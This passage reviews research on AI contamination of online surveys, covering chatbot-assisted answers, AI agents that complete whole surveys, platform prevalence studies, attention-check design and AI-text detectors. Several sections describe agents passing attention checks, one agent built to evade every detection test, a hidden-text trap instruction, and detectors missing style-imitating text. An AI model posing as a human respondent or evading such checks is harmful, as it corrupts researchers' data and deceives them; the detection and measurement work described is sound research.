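Language model use can also be counted by answer, which can give a much lower rate than counting by submission. If one participant in a survey of 100 people asks a chatbot about three of the 40 questions, 1% of submissions are assisted but only 0.075% of answers (3 of 4,000). Researchers who discard the whole submission lose 37 answers that may have been the participant's own, although they may reasonably doubt that person's honesty.

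These distinctions don't explain the gap between MTurk and Prolific. Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on both, admitting only workers in the United States with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have controlled many of the accounts. Some people may also have clicked "yes" at random when asked if they had used AI, but random clicking doesn't explain the repeated pasting in most of the MTurk cases.

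The 8% on Prolific is easier to explain. It comes from only 50 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, and a longer version of the survey flagged just one person in 50. The survey also required several written answers, which probably attracts more AI use than the average Prolific study. A few per cent is a reasonable estimate for short surveys of this kind on Prolific. There is no comparable evidence from chat histories for MTurk or for marketplaces such as Lucid.

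### Ratings and labels

Most human value data consists of ratings and labels, but much less is known about AI use on these than on writing. In the chat histories, about 53% of assisted submissions involved what Sehgal and colleagues call bounded answers, such as a choice, a rating or a number. In 55%, ChatGPT supplied content, not just wording, for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation. The categories overlap because a worker could ask for help with several questions.

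These are shares of assisted submissions, not of rating tasks. The same numbers imply that ChatGPT helped with a bounded answer in about 0.5% of all submissions. Since most surveys contain many such questions, the rate per rating must be far lower. The published results combine labelling with questions about attitudes and personal matters, so they give no separate rate for paid labelling. A labelling task with long texts and a strict requester could attract more AI use than an opinion survey, because the worker has more to read and more reason to fear a wrong answer.

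Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions, so it would have missed the roughly 42% of assisted submissions in which workers had no AI help on free-form answers.

A fluent written answer is not good evidence that the ratings beside it are sincere, because a worker who pastes in a model's prose may still fill in the ratings without it, and carelessly. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood a paragraph. Three current chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of other participants. Suspected AI users also reported being more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether those ratings came from a model or from indiscriminate clicking, and the difference between the platforms complicates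 this comparison too.

A low average rate of AI use can be misleading, depending on how a dataset was built. In a survey that each person answers once, a heavy AI user spoils only one submission, but in a project like Social Chemistry 101, where a small group of workers wrote everything, the same user could add thousands of entries that share one model's tendencies. For such projects, it matters most whether any of the most productive workers use AI regularly, and a platform-wide average of 1% doesn't show this.

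## AI agents that complete whole surveys

An AI agent reads the survey pages, picks the answers and submits the survey by itself, so the worker doesn't have to copy questions into a chatbot and enter its replies. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, calls this full delegation, as opposed to partial use of a model. Under full delegation, every rating a worker submitted in a value survey would come from a model.

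There is strong evidence that AI agents can pass as human respondents, but the evidence that they are answering researchers' actual surveys is mixed and depends heavily on the platform.

### Passing as a respondent

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, according to the abstract reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He described language models as a potential existential threat to online survey research in his article, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025.

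Later work has also found that agents answer well. Researchers at Prolific and elsewhere ran three chatbots through a survey in 2026, and the chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures of quality, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Agents are also hard to recognise from their answers alone. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors did little better than chance on surveys completed by agents playing assigned characters. Detectors were measured by AUROC, the probability that a random machine response gets a higher suspicion score than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that looked for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average from 0.61 to 0.75, which still means that the human response would get the higher suspicion score in about one pair out of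 four.

### The exchange in PNAS

In February 2026, PNAS published *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026), a letter that extended Westwood's warning to experiments that measure reaction times. The researchers had given 39 Prolific participants a task in which a cue draws attention to part of the screen before a target appears. Human reaction times normally include a tail of slow responses, vary more in conditions where people are slower, and are related from one trial to the next. Several participants' reaction times lacked some of these features and resembled those of a bot that the researchers had simulated.

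The simulated bot was a set of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the researchers had not observed a real bot doing the task. If each of the three signs wrongly flagged 5% of humans, independently of the others, five or six of the 39 would show at least one by chance. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that the signs did not all appear in the same participants because bots differ in sophistication, but chance would also produce that pattern. A reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data, compared them with data from a similar offline task, and called the concerns unfounded. It also argued that nobody could profitably build a bot for one such task.

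Westwood and Samuel Frederick answered the letter in PNAS with a reply whose title called AI contamination of surveys "real and substantial". Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, describe the reply as an initial audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed Prolific users about chatbots.) According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick found a 4.4% rate of AI assistance and projected an inflation of 2.3 percentage points at that rate.

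If the result is a simple percentage, AI-assisted answers that make up 4.4% of the total can shift it by 2.3 points only if they differ from the other answers by about 52 points (2.3 ÷ 0.044). This could happen on a question that divides people but that a model almost always answers the same way. On most questions the gap would probably be smaller. The 4.4% is a poor estimate of the share of agents, because typing and pasting records also flag people who copy an answer from a chatbot.

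Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026) submitted *Reply to Westwood* to PNAS on 27 February and published it themselves after the journal rejected it on 22 May. They argue that Westwood mixed up three things: people who get help from a model, agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a panel with no human involvement. To work alone on Prolific or CloudResearch, an agent would have to give good answers, build up a credible account history and get past checks for coordinated activity across many surveys.

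That argument is good against large numbers of invented respondents, but weaker against a real person who passes Prolific's identity checks and later gives an agent the link to a survey. This person has the usual financial reason to save effort, and because the account is genuine, a platform would have to catch the agent during the survey.

Rothschild and colleagues also think the rate reported in the reply is inflated, because they saw no sign that Westwood and Frederick had first used the established methods for detecting and reducing AI use. Researchers who use these methods should expect less AI use, but a rate measured without them is still useful because it shows how much to expect by default.

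The rejected letter's last complaint is that Westwood withheld his code, and that Westwood and Frederick did not provide their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. Others could misuse an agent that passes quality checks, but that reason for withholding material hardly applies to a sampling protocol. Of the letter's five authors, Andrew Gordon works at Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise the company.

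### Prolific's count on ten platforms

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt so far to count agents in real samples. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 5,200 respondents under 13 conditions on 10 platforms. Their main test was Prolific's own detector, which looks for signs of an automated environment, and they used six behavioural indicators as a second check.

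The researchers flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk as coming from agents, and at most 1% on every other platform. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses showed low consistency, comprehension and honesty, whereas chatbots the team ran through the same survey did better than people. The researchers concluded that the flagged responses looked more like the work of traditional scripted bots than of agents built on language models. This is plausible, but some workers might be using cheap or badly configured agents that also give poor answers.

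In a pilot, the detector flagged all 125 surveys that agents had completed and none of the 124 that people had. The people were Prolific participants with the highest approval ratings (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Prolific had good reason to think they were human, but nobody watched them take the survey. Even with no false alarms among 124 people, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so the few detections outside MTurk could all be mistakes. Only five agents completed the 125 agent surveys, 25 each, so the perfect score is much weaker evidence about other agents. The detector's sensitivity to scripted bots is unknown because the pilot included none.

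Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome, and that nobody could verify the claims because the company had not given outside researchers access to its detector. Prolific funded the study. Two of the authors work for the company, and a third used to advise it. The other authors are academics who said the company had not paid them.

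The objection is serious. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, describes a guarantee under which Prolific pays customers twice the cost of a response if an agent is detected in their study. Low detection rates on its own platform therefore benefit Prolific both financially and in reputation. Customers can use the detector in their own Prolific studies, but this does not let them inspect it or repeat the comparison of platforms.

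Keeping the detector's methods secret makes it harder to evade. Prolific could still let an independent group test the detector on people and agents that the group chooses, without revealing how it works. Until such a test is done, the 1% figure needs support from studies that used other methods.

### The seven-platform study

The best independent evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, a university team that published its results in PNAS in October 2026 after releasing them as a preprint. The team put 12 AI detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents, and to respondents on seven platforms.

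Zhang and colleagues used the results from people tested in person to discard bad tests. Some tests had failure rates above 16% among these people, so a researcher using them online would have mistaken many humans for machines. The researchers kept five tests that fewer than 2% of the people failed and more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents failed. They classified anyone who failed any of the five as potential AI, which flagged 2.4% of the people and all the commercial agents given general instructions.

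The last column of the table uses the earlier correction for imperfect screens, with a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 2.4%. For Prolific, this gives (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) = 3.7%.

| Sample | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of five tests | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
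| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

These samples are small. Only 12 people failed on Prolific, a rate not significantly higher than that of the people tested in person. Given sampling error alone, Prolific's corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 8%, and MTurk's from roughly 30% to 50%. MTurk clearly did worst, but the order of the other platforms is less certain. Prolific's failure rate, for example, was not significantly lower than those of Verasight, Connect or Cint.

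The assumption that the tests catch every agent is fairly well supported. Independent experts who had not seen the survey designed six agents to complete it undetected, and the tests caught all six every time. The tests were less reliable when a person helped the agent. The detection rate for one commercial agent used this way fell to 67%, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the survey's design lowered it. If every agent were that hard to catch, the estimates would rise to about 6% for Prolific and 60% for MTurk.

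One further agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people. Zhang and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that many such agents are earning money undetected. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find this less reassuring, because the cost of running AI agents has fallen quickly. The cost also matters less to someone who wants to change a survey's result, a danger Westwood raised, because that person does not need to make a profit.

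### What a failed test shows

The corrected estimates also assume that people online fail the tests as rarely as people in a room with a research assistant. People online probably fail more often, because they can look up answers or paste in text, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could make them fail. If 6% of unsupervised humans failed at least one test, the estimate for Prolific would be zero.

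The typing test was the most effective of the five and accounts for 37 of the 41 failures on MTurk. It flags unusually fast or regular typing, very few keystrokes, and some kinds of pasting. An agent would fail it, but so might a scripted bot or a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin saw widespread pasting on MTurk but found no browser-operating agents in any of their surveys, which had 250 participants in total.

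On Prolific, the first two tests flagged five people between them, and the third flagged seven more, for a total of 12. The third test used transparent text to hide an instruction for software to choose an unlikely answer. People can't see such text, but someone who copies a whole question into a chatbot may copy the instruction too and then enter the chatbot's answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who get help from a model. The tests could also flag some of those people as potential agents.

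Failing a test is therefore decent evidence that something unusual happened, but not that an agent completed the survey. Tchernichovski and Jacoby overlook this when they take failure rates of 6% to 41% as proof that AI bots have penetrated all the major platforms to that extent. The lowest rate does not differ significantly from the failure rate among people whom researchers watched taking the survey.

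The two studies differ less once we account for their tests. Both covered MTurk, where Zhang and colleagues flagged 41% and Gordon and colleagues flagged 11% to 16%. Prolific's detector is designed to detect automation, so it should not flag a person who merely pastes text. If both studies had sampled the same mix of workers, people using chatbots or looking up answers could account for much of the 25-to-30-point gap. But the mix may have differed, since Gordon and colleagues recruited workers with high approval ratings.

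Gordon and colleagues found failure rates of at most 1% on every platform except MTurk, while the six platforms other than MTurk in the seven-platform study all had rates of at least 6%. The two studies may not have covered the same platforms, but that is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap, so their tests must have measured partly different things. On Prolific, the typing test alone flagged three of 200 people (1.5%), close to the 1% maximum Gordon and colleagues found.

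The studies suggest that agents completed very few surveys on Prolific in early 2026. Agents may have been more common on Qualtrics and Clickworker, where even the typing test flagged about one respondent in ten. On MTurk, software probably completed at least a tenth of surveys, though much of it may have been conventional scripts rather than AI agents.

Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The MTurk sample averaged 2.33 and the people tested in person 0.86. When the researchers removed the flagged responses, whoever produced them, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

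This is a clear warning for anyone building a human reference, but removing the flagged responses may not have produced the true average. People who use AI on surveys probably find it more acceptable than others do. If some flagged respondents were people who held that view, excluding them made the sample look stricter than the workers were.

### Human quality by type of platform

Gordon and colleagues also scored human respondents on seven measures of behaviour. Direct panels did better on nearly all of them than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces. The differences between platform types were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using language models.

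That is to be expected if agents are rare. If 1% of respondents are agents, they can move the average of a yes/no question by at most one percentage point, even if they all give the opposite answer to every human. Careless answers from a quarter of respondents can easily distort the average more. The comparison would be less favourable to humans on a platform with as much automation as MTurk had.

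Bradley also reports that, at a 90% quality threshold, a good respondent cost $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces, although marketplaces charged less per response. The cost of a good respondent is the price of a response divided by the share of responses that meet the threshold. If a marketplace response cost $3, for example, a cost of $74.43 would mean that only 4% met the threshold. A more lenient threshold could therefore make the ninefold gap much smaller.

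Prolific is a direct panel, so this result suits the company at least as well as the low count of agents does. But the result has better outside support, because Prolific and CloudResearch also did better than Qualtrics and MTurk in the independent comparison by Douglas and colleagues.

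## How well attention checks work

On most platforms, careless people still distort results more than AI agents do, and researchers usually use attention checks to guard against carelessness. The term "attention check" covers at least five kinds of question, which test different things.

### Five kinds of check

The table gives an example of each. In the last two examples, the respondent has just read a short story about a woman who finds a wallet and keeps it. The wallet's owner is rich in one version of the story and poor in the other.

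| Type | Sample item | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional manipulation check | "Which sports do you play?", below a paragraph that tells readers to ignore the question and click the page title | The person read a long instruction to the end |
| Instructed-response item | "Please choose 'disagree' here", in a list of opinions | The person read that line |
| Bogus item | "Have you ever had a fatal heart attack while watching TV?" | The person read the question and took it literally |
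| Factual check | "What did the woman find?" | The person took in the story |
| Manipulation check | "Was the owner rich or poor?" | The person noticed the detail that differs between versions |

Kung and colleagues (2018) describe the instructional manipulation check as an elaborate item that hides the cue to the right answer in a lengthy instruction. Someone who reads every question but skips routine-looking introductions will fail it, even if their other answers are good. An instructed-response item takes only a line, and Kung and colleagues say such items have been very successful at screening out careless respondents. However, someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale has a one-in-five chance of passing.

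Factual checks suit moral surveys because they test whether people took in the text they are judging. They also test memory and reading ability, so some careful people will fail a hard question about a long passage.

A failed manipulation check may be the researcher's fault. *Secondary benefits of manipulation checks* notes that many experiments in public administration rely on subtle cues, which participants may miss. If half of an attentive sample reads a story about a wallet and can't say whether its owner was rich, the story probably didn't make that clear enough.

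### Do people who fail give worse answers?

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced the first type in *Instructional manipulation checks* and tested whether it measured effort. They put one in a packet of paper questionnaires at Stanford University. Of the students with no particular interest in psychology, 29% failed, compared with 18% of those thinking of studying the subject. In a third group, also with no particular interest but watched by a supervisor, 14% failed.

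They then asked 213 New York University students to imagine lying on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch a soda, and to say how much they would pay for it. For half of them the soda came from a fancy resort, and for the rest from a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more for the resort's soda, although the two versions of the question differ by only a few words.

In the whole sample, the source made no significant difference. But 46% of the students failed a check later in the survey. Those who passed offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's, while those who failed showed no significant difference. The students who failed also finished faster, in 153 seconds compared with 191, and gave less consistent answers on a personality scale. Their answers to positively and negatively worded statements correlated at −0.28, compared with −0.57 among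 those who passed. (A perfectly consistent group would be close to −1.)

Speed and inconsistency are independent signs of carelessness, so the check was clearly detecting some real carelessness. The evidence that people who failed it ignored where the soda came from is weaker. The price gap did not differ significantly between those who passed and those who failed, and the offers from those who failed varied too much for the experiment to show whether they ignored the source.

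Failure rates also depend on how hard the check is. Oppenheimer and colleagues gave more than 1,000 students a much shorter version, which asked them to click a blue circle and ignore the rating scale above it. About 7% failed. Failure rates from different checks therefore aren't directly comparable.

Peer and colleagues tested whether requesters could rely on workers' approval ratings instead of attention checks. Among workers with ratings above 95%, 2.6% failed at least one of three well-known checks, compared with 33.9% of workers with lower ratings. On an 18-question scale of how much people enjoy thinking, Cronbach's alpha was 0.76 among workers who failed a check and 0.94 among those who passed. Highly rated workers gave equally good data whether or not the survey included checks, so Peer and colleagues recommended selecting workers by rating instead of using checks.

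That advice, from 2014, is out of date. It came with a warning that requesters might be approving too much work, in which case ratings would lose their meaning and checks might become necessary again. By 2025, even a minimum rating of 98% did not keep suspected AI users out of Xu and Malkin's MTurk sample.

A passed check is harder to interpret when workers have had practice with similar checks. In a second experiment, Peer and colleagues wrote three new checks and gave them only to highly rated workers. Among those with more than 500 completed tasks, 20% failed at least one check, compared with 29% of those with fewer than 100. Both rates far exceed the 2.6% for the well-known checks, perhaps because workers had learned to recognise those. But the new checks were also harder, and one asked people to give a false answer, add three to it and enter the result as their next answer.

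Hauser and Schwarz (2016) found that MTurk participants did better on attention checks than people in university subject pools. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, took this as a sign that MTurk workers were more attentive than other samples. Better performance on attention checks can't support that conclusion today, because Esch and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that MTurk workers can pass the checks without paying attention to the rest of a survey.

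### How much one check can tell

If 100 of 1,000 respondents are careless, a check with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 60 of them, along with 45 of the 900 attentive respondents. Excluding everyone flagged would reduce the careless share from 10% to 4.5% (40 of the remaining 895), but 43% of the people excluded would be attentive.

On a well-screened panel, the check does worse. If only 20 of the 1,000 people are careless, it flags 12 of them along with 49 attentive people, so about four in five exclusions are mistakes.

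Using several checks helps, but how much depends on the exclusion rule. The table covers the original 100 careless respondents, assuming that each person's results on the three checks are independent.

| Rule for exclusion | Careless people excluded | Attentive people excluded | Careless share of those excluded | Careless share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single check | 60 | 45 | 57% | 4.5% |
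| Fails any of three checks | 94 | 128 | 42% | 0.8% |
| Fails at least two of three | 65 | 7 | 91% | 3.8% |

Excluding people who fail any check gives the cleanest data but removes about one attentive person in seven. Excluding only those who fail at least two keeps almost all attentive people and still catches slightly more careless people than a single check would. The second rule is better for deciding whom to refuse payment. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a worker who recognises one trick question probably recognises the others.

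Researchers can also keep all respondents and score each one by the number of checks passed. Aronow and colleagues report that Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) suggested measuring attention on a continuum and showing the results at each level. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on the researcher's choice of cutoff. Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2019) note that inattentive respondents weaken the correlations between questions and make null results more likely. A correlation that gets stronger as the attention score rises would fit that pattern.

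The 60% in the example is an assumption, and one of the few real figures is much lower. The attention check in Pew's study caught 16% of bogus respondents. If the single check in the example caught the same share of careless respondents, 8.9% of the remaining sample would still be careless, only slightly less than the original 10%. Pew's check may have caught a larger share of the careless respondents, because not all bogus respondents were careless.

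### Excluding people after the treatment

Many researchers exclude people who fail a check placed after the treatment, which is whatever the experiment varies, such as the version of a story. This can make the treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Aronow and colleagues found 59 articles, some in leading journals, and 36 dissertations that had excluded people this way.

Suppose 200 people receive an invented news story about the economy. Half get a version in which the economy is shrinking, and half get one in which it is growing. A check then asks which version they got. In each group, 60 people read the story and answer correctly, while the other 40 skip it and guess from what they already believed about the economy. Half of those who read the story are pessimists, as are half of those who skip it.

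The 20 pessimists who skipped the "shrinking" story guess right and stay in the sample, while the researcher removes those who skipped the "growing" story because they guess wrong. The reverse happens with optimists. After the exclusions, pessimists make up 50 of the 80 people left in the "shrinking" half and 30 of the 80 in the "growing" half.

Now suppose that 70% of pessimists and 30% of optimists support higher unemployment benefits, whatever they have just read. Among those left, support will be 55% in the half that read the bad news and 45% in the other half. The bad news will seem to have raised support by ten points, although it changed nobody's mind. In a real experiment that used fictional stories of economic decline and prosperity, people's answers to the check also reflected their earlier beliefs about the economy.

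The failure rate was 20% in both halves of this example, so comparing rates would not have revealed the problem. Aronow and colleagues prove the general point and show it in real data. They repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 MTurk workers. In two of the versions, 6.4% and 7.5% of people failed the check, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first and 63.7% in the second.

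In the experiment, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans whether they would approve of a nuclear strike on an al Qaeda weapons laboratory. Participants read a story in which nuclear weapons were 90% effective and conventional weapons were 90%, 70% or 45% effective. The check asked whether, according to the story, the two kinds of weapon would work equally well or nuclear weapons had a moderate or a large advantage. Some people who had read the 70% version thought that nuclear weapons were much more effective, which the researchers counted as a failure.

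Those people may well have read carefully and considered 20 points a large difference. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone in their own sample, support for the nuclear option was practically the same in the 70% and 45% versions. When they excluded the people who failed, support in the 70% version looked weaker, which made Americans seem more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the full sample was.

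A researcher may still want to know the effect among people who would pass the check whichever version they saw. The data usually give only a range for this. With two versions, the share of one version's passers who might have failed under the other is at most

share to trim = (failure rate in the other version) / (pass rate in this version)

In the economy example this is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. The researcher calculates the average twice, once without the quarter of passers who gave the highest answers and once without the quarter who gave the lowest. Support among people who would always pass could be anywhere from 40% to 73% in the "shrinking" half and from 27% to 60% in the "growing" half, so the true effect of the story could be anywhere from −20 to +47 points. With more than two versions, the failure rates of all the others add up and the range widens further. In the nuclear replication,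 the ranges for the three versions overlapped, so the researchers could not fully separate them.

Aronow and colleagues recommend keeping everyone and comparing the groups as originally assigned. This estimates the effect of giving people a version, whether or not they read it. Inattention shrinks the estimated effect but doesn't create one where none exists. If a story moves its readers by ten points and 40% of the group skip it, the group average moves by only six.

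The same problem arises in data on people's values whenever researchers compare versions of a moral question. In the trolley dilemma, for example, participants may remember a story about pushing someone better than one about flipping a switch. If a researcher excluded participants who forgot what the person in the story did, the remaining groups would differ in more than the version they read.

### Checks before the treatment

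If an attention check comes before participants see different versions of an experiment, the version they see can't affect whether they pass. Researchers can then exclude those who fail without biasing the comparison, although the result applies only to people attentive enough to pass. In the soda experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put their check after the question about price. The check had nothing to do with sodas, so where the drink came from probably didn't affect who passed, but an earlier check would have ruled this out.

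An early check should also resemble the task that follows. *Analyze the Attentive & Bypass Bias* (2020), a preprint by Kane, Velez and Barabas, proposes mock vignettes for this purpose, which are short passages that describe a situation or a policy. Before the real experiment, everyone reads the same mock vignette, similar in content to those in political science experiments, and answers factual questions about it. The researcher then examines whether the experiment's effect is larger among people who answered more of the questions correctly.

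Kane and his co-authors repeated several experiments with national samples and found stronger effects among people who did well on questions about a mock passage. These questions also did slightly better than other measures of attention. However, they make the survey longer, and a person who reads the mock passage may still skim the real one. In a survey about morality, the mock passage should not raise moral questions, because they could influence later answers.

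According to SurveyEngine's *The science of attention checks*, Berinsky and co-authors argue that excluding inattentive people makes treatments look more powerful than they are, because people are inattentive in real life too. This is a good objection to excluding them if the aim is to predict how the public will react to a leaflet that many people will only glance at. It is weaker for a human reference, which should record what people think once they have understood the question. A researcher building one can reasonably require attention, but still has to consider who fails the checks.

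### Who gets excluded

SurveyEngine reports that Anduiza and Galais (2016) found that people who failed an instructional manipulation check were younger, less educated and less interested in the survey's topic than those who passed. They were also more like the average member of the general population. Strict screening could therefore make answers more consistent but the sample less representative of the public.

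Oppenheimer and colleagues found no differences by age or gender, but their participants were students at one university, who vary little in age and education. They suggested that a more diverse sample might reveal differences by culture or education. Language could also matter, since a long paragraph with a hidden instruction is harder to read in a second language. A researcher comparing values across countries with the same English check might mistake limited English for carelessness and exclude many of the people whose answers would have shown how values differ.

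Excluding people changes an average by the share excluded multiplied by the gap between the average views of those kept and those excluded. If 60% of the people kept think an act is wrong, but only 40% of those excluded would think so on a careful reading, excluding 15% of the sample raises the result by three points (0.15 × 20), from 57% to 60%.

Weighting can restore the balance between age groups by giving more weight to the young people who passed. But if those who failed would have given different answers, their views are still missing. Minority views are especially vulnerable to being underrepresented in this way. Suppose 8% of people hold an unusual moral view, and 30% of them fail a check that 10% of everyone else fail. Their share of the remaining sample falls to 6.3%, and a model that ignores the view will seem to match people slightly better than it does.

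Keeping the careless answers would not solve this, because they don't reflect those people's views either. A better approach is to get people to read. In their second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check at the start and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. Of 144 students, 50 failed the first time. Of those, 35 passed on the second attempt, and all had passed by the fifth.

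Those 50 students then answered much like the students who had passed on the first try. They offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, compared with $2.96 and $2.02 in the other group. They were also at least as consistent on the personality scale. Most had apparently failed because they weren't reading, not because they thought differently about prices.

This is encouraging for value surveys, because retries keep people who would otherwise be excluded. But the experiment had no group that saw the early check without having to repeat it, so the retries may not explain all of the improvement. The participants were also students in a short study for course credit or $10. A crowdworker paid per task could read one paragraph carefully to pass the check and then go back to skimming.

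Checks might also annoy careful people by implying that the researcher distrusts them. Oppenheimer and colleagues received no complaints from the hundreds of people in their studies, but warned that participants in other cultures could react differently.

### What a passed check means now

The calculations so far assume that every respondent is human. AI agents such as Westwood's pass standard attention checks almost every time, so screening removes some people and leaves nearly all the agents.

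Suppose that 850 of 1,000 respondents are attentive people, 100 are careless people and 50 are agents. The single check from the earlier example would keep about 808 attentive people, 40 careless people and all 50 agents. The careless share falls from 10% to 4.5%, but the agents' share rises from 5% to 5.6%. Using three such checks and excluding anyone who fails one would raise the agents' share to 6.3%.

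In this example, passing the check multiplies the odds that a human respondent was attentive rather than careless by about 2.4 (0.95/0.40). It slightly lowers the odds that the respondent was an attentive person rather than an agent, because agents pass more often than attentive people do. Attention checks therefore still help screen out careless people, but passing one is no evidence that a person answered.

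A passed check is also weaker evidence that a human respondent was attentive than it was before chatbots. A worker can paste only the questions that look like tests into a chatbot, enter the correct answers it gives and click through the moral questions at random. A researcher who accepts submissions because they pass the checks would pay that worker in full and keep the random answers.

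## Detecting model-written and machine-entered answers

AI agents pass attention checks because the checks only test whether a respondent reads and follows instructions, which language models do well. To find answers that a model wrote or software entered, researchers look at the wording, how the text got into the form, and signs of automation in the browser. All of these screens sometimes flag honest people, and the reliability of a flag depends on how common AI use is in the study.

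### How often a flag is right

Suppose a screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If 1% of 10,000 answers are AI-assisted, it flags 90 of the 100 assisted answers and 198 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 288 flags, about 31%, are right. If 30% of the answers are assisted, it flags 2,700 of the 3,000 assisted answers and 140 of the 7,000 others, so about 95% of the flags are right. In the symbols used earlier for the true share, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate:

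share of flags that are right = p × S / (p × S + (1 − p) × F)

Participants used ChatGPT for about 1% of submissions in the donated Prolific histories, while estimated language model use in the Prolific summarising task was roughly 30%. A screen that works well for summaries could therefore flag mostly people who did not use a language model in an ordinary survey.

If 1% of answers are assisted, a screen would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right. To be confident that the rate is that low, a researcher would have to run the screen on about 3,000 human answers without a false alarm.

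Flagging only answers that fail two screens greatly reduces false flags if the screens' errors are independent. With two screens as good as the one in the example, about 95% of flags would be right even at the 1% rate, though sensitivity would fall to 81%. But errors can coincide, since a person who writes in their own language and pastes in a machine translation might fail both a paste check and a test of wording.

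### Text classifiers

A text classifier scores each passage for how much it resembles model-written text and flags those that score above a threshold. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial classifiers and an open-source one built on RoBERTa, an older language model. They used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and matching passages from each of four newer models. The table gives the results for product reviews, which averaged about 80 words.

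| Classifier | Human reviews wrongly flagged | Model-written reviews missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0% to 0.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0% to 1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5% to 5% |
| RoBERTa | 31% | 26% to 51% |

The commercial classifiers did well, but their results are best-case figures because the researchers set each threshold using the same passages they tested. The best threshold for Pangram was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a researcher without labelled answers to a particular survey question can't know where to set it.

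Survey answers are also often shorter than reviews. Even the suspected AI answers in Xu and Malkin's drone survey had a median length of 31 words. Short passages give a classifier less to analyse, as the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business explains in its account of the classifier tests. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked well on passages under 50 words, but that GPTZero and OriginalityAI were unsuitable for them.

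In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested the three commercial classifiers on passages of about 500 words written by people and by newer language models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and OriginalityAI flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the text that models wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% when the models imitated a particular author's style. The human passages came from well-known writers, so the low false-positive rates may not apply to crowdworkers' hurried prose.

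*Who Writes What* (2025) reports that open-source classifiers vary widely in how often they flag human text as model-written when the user sets the threshold at 0.5. The rate was 0% for Binoculars, 23% for Fast-DetectGPT and 96% for LLMDet.

Asking a chatbot whether a model wrote an answer is also risky. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) tested this on answers from four studies run before 2022, when the public had little access to language models. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 6% of the answers as model-written, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrongly flagged over 40%.

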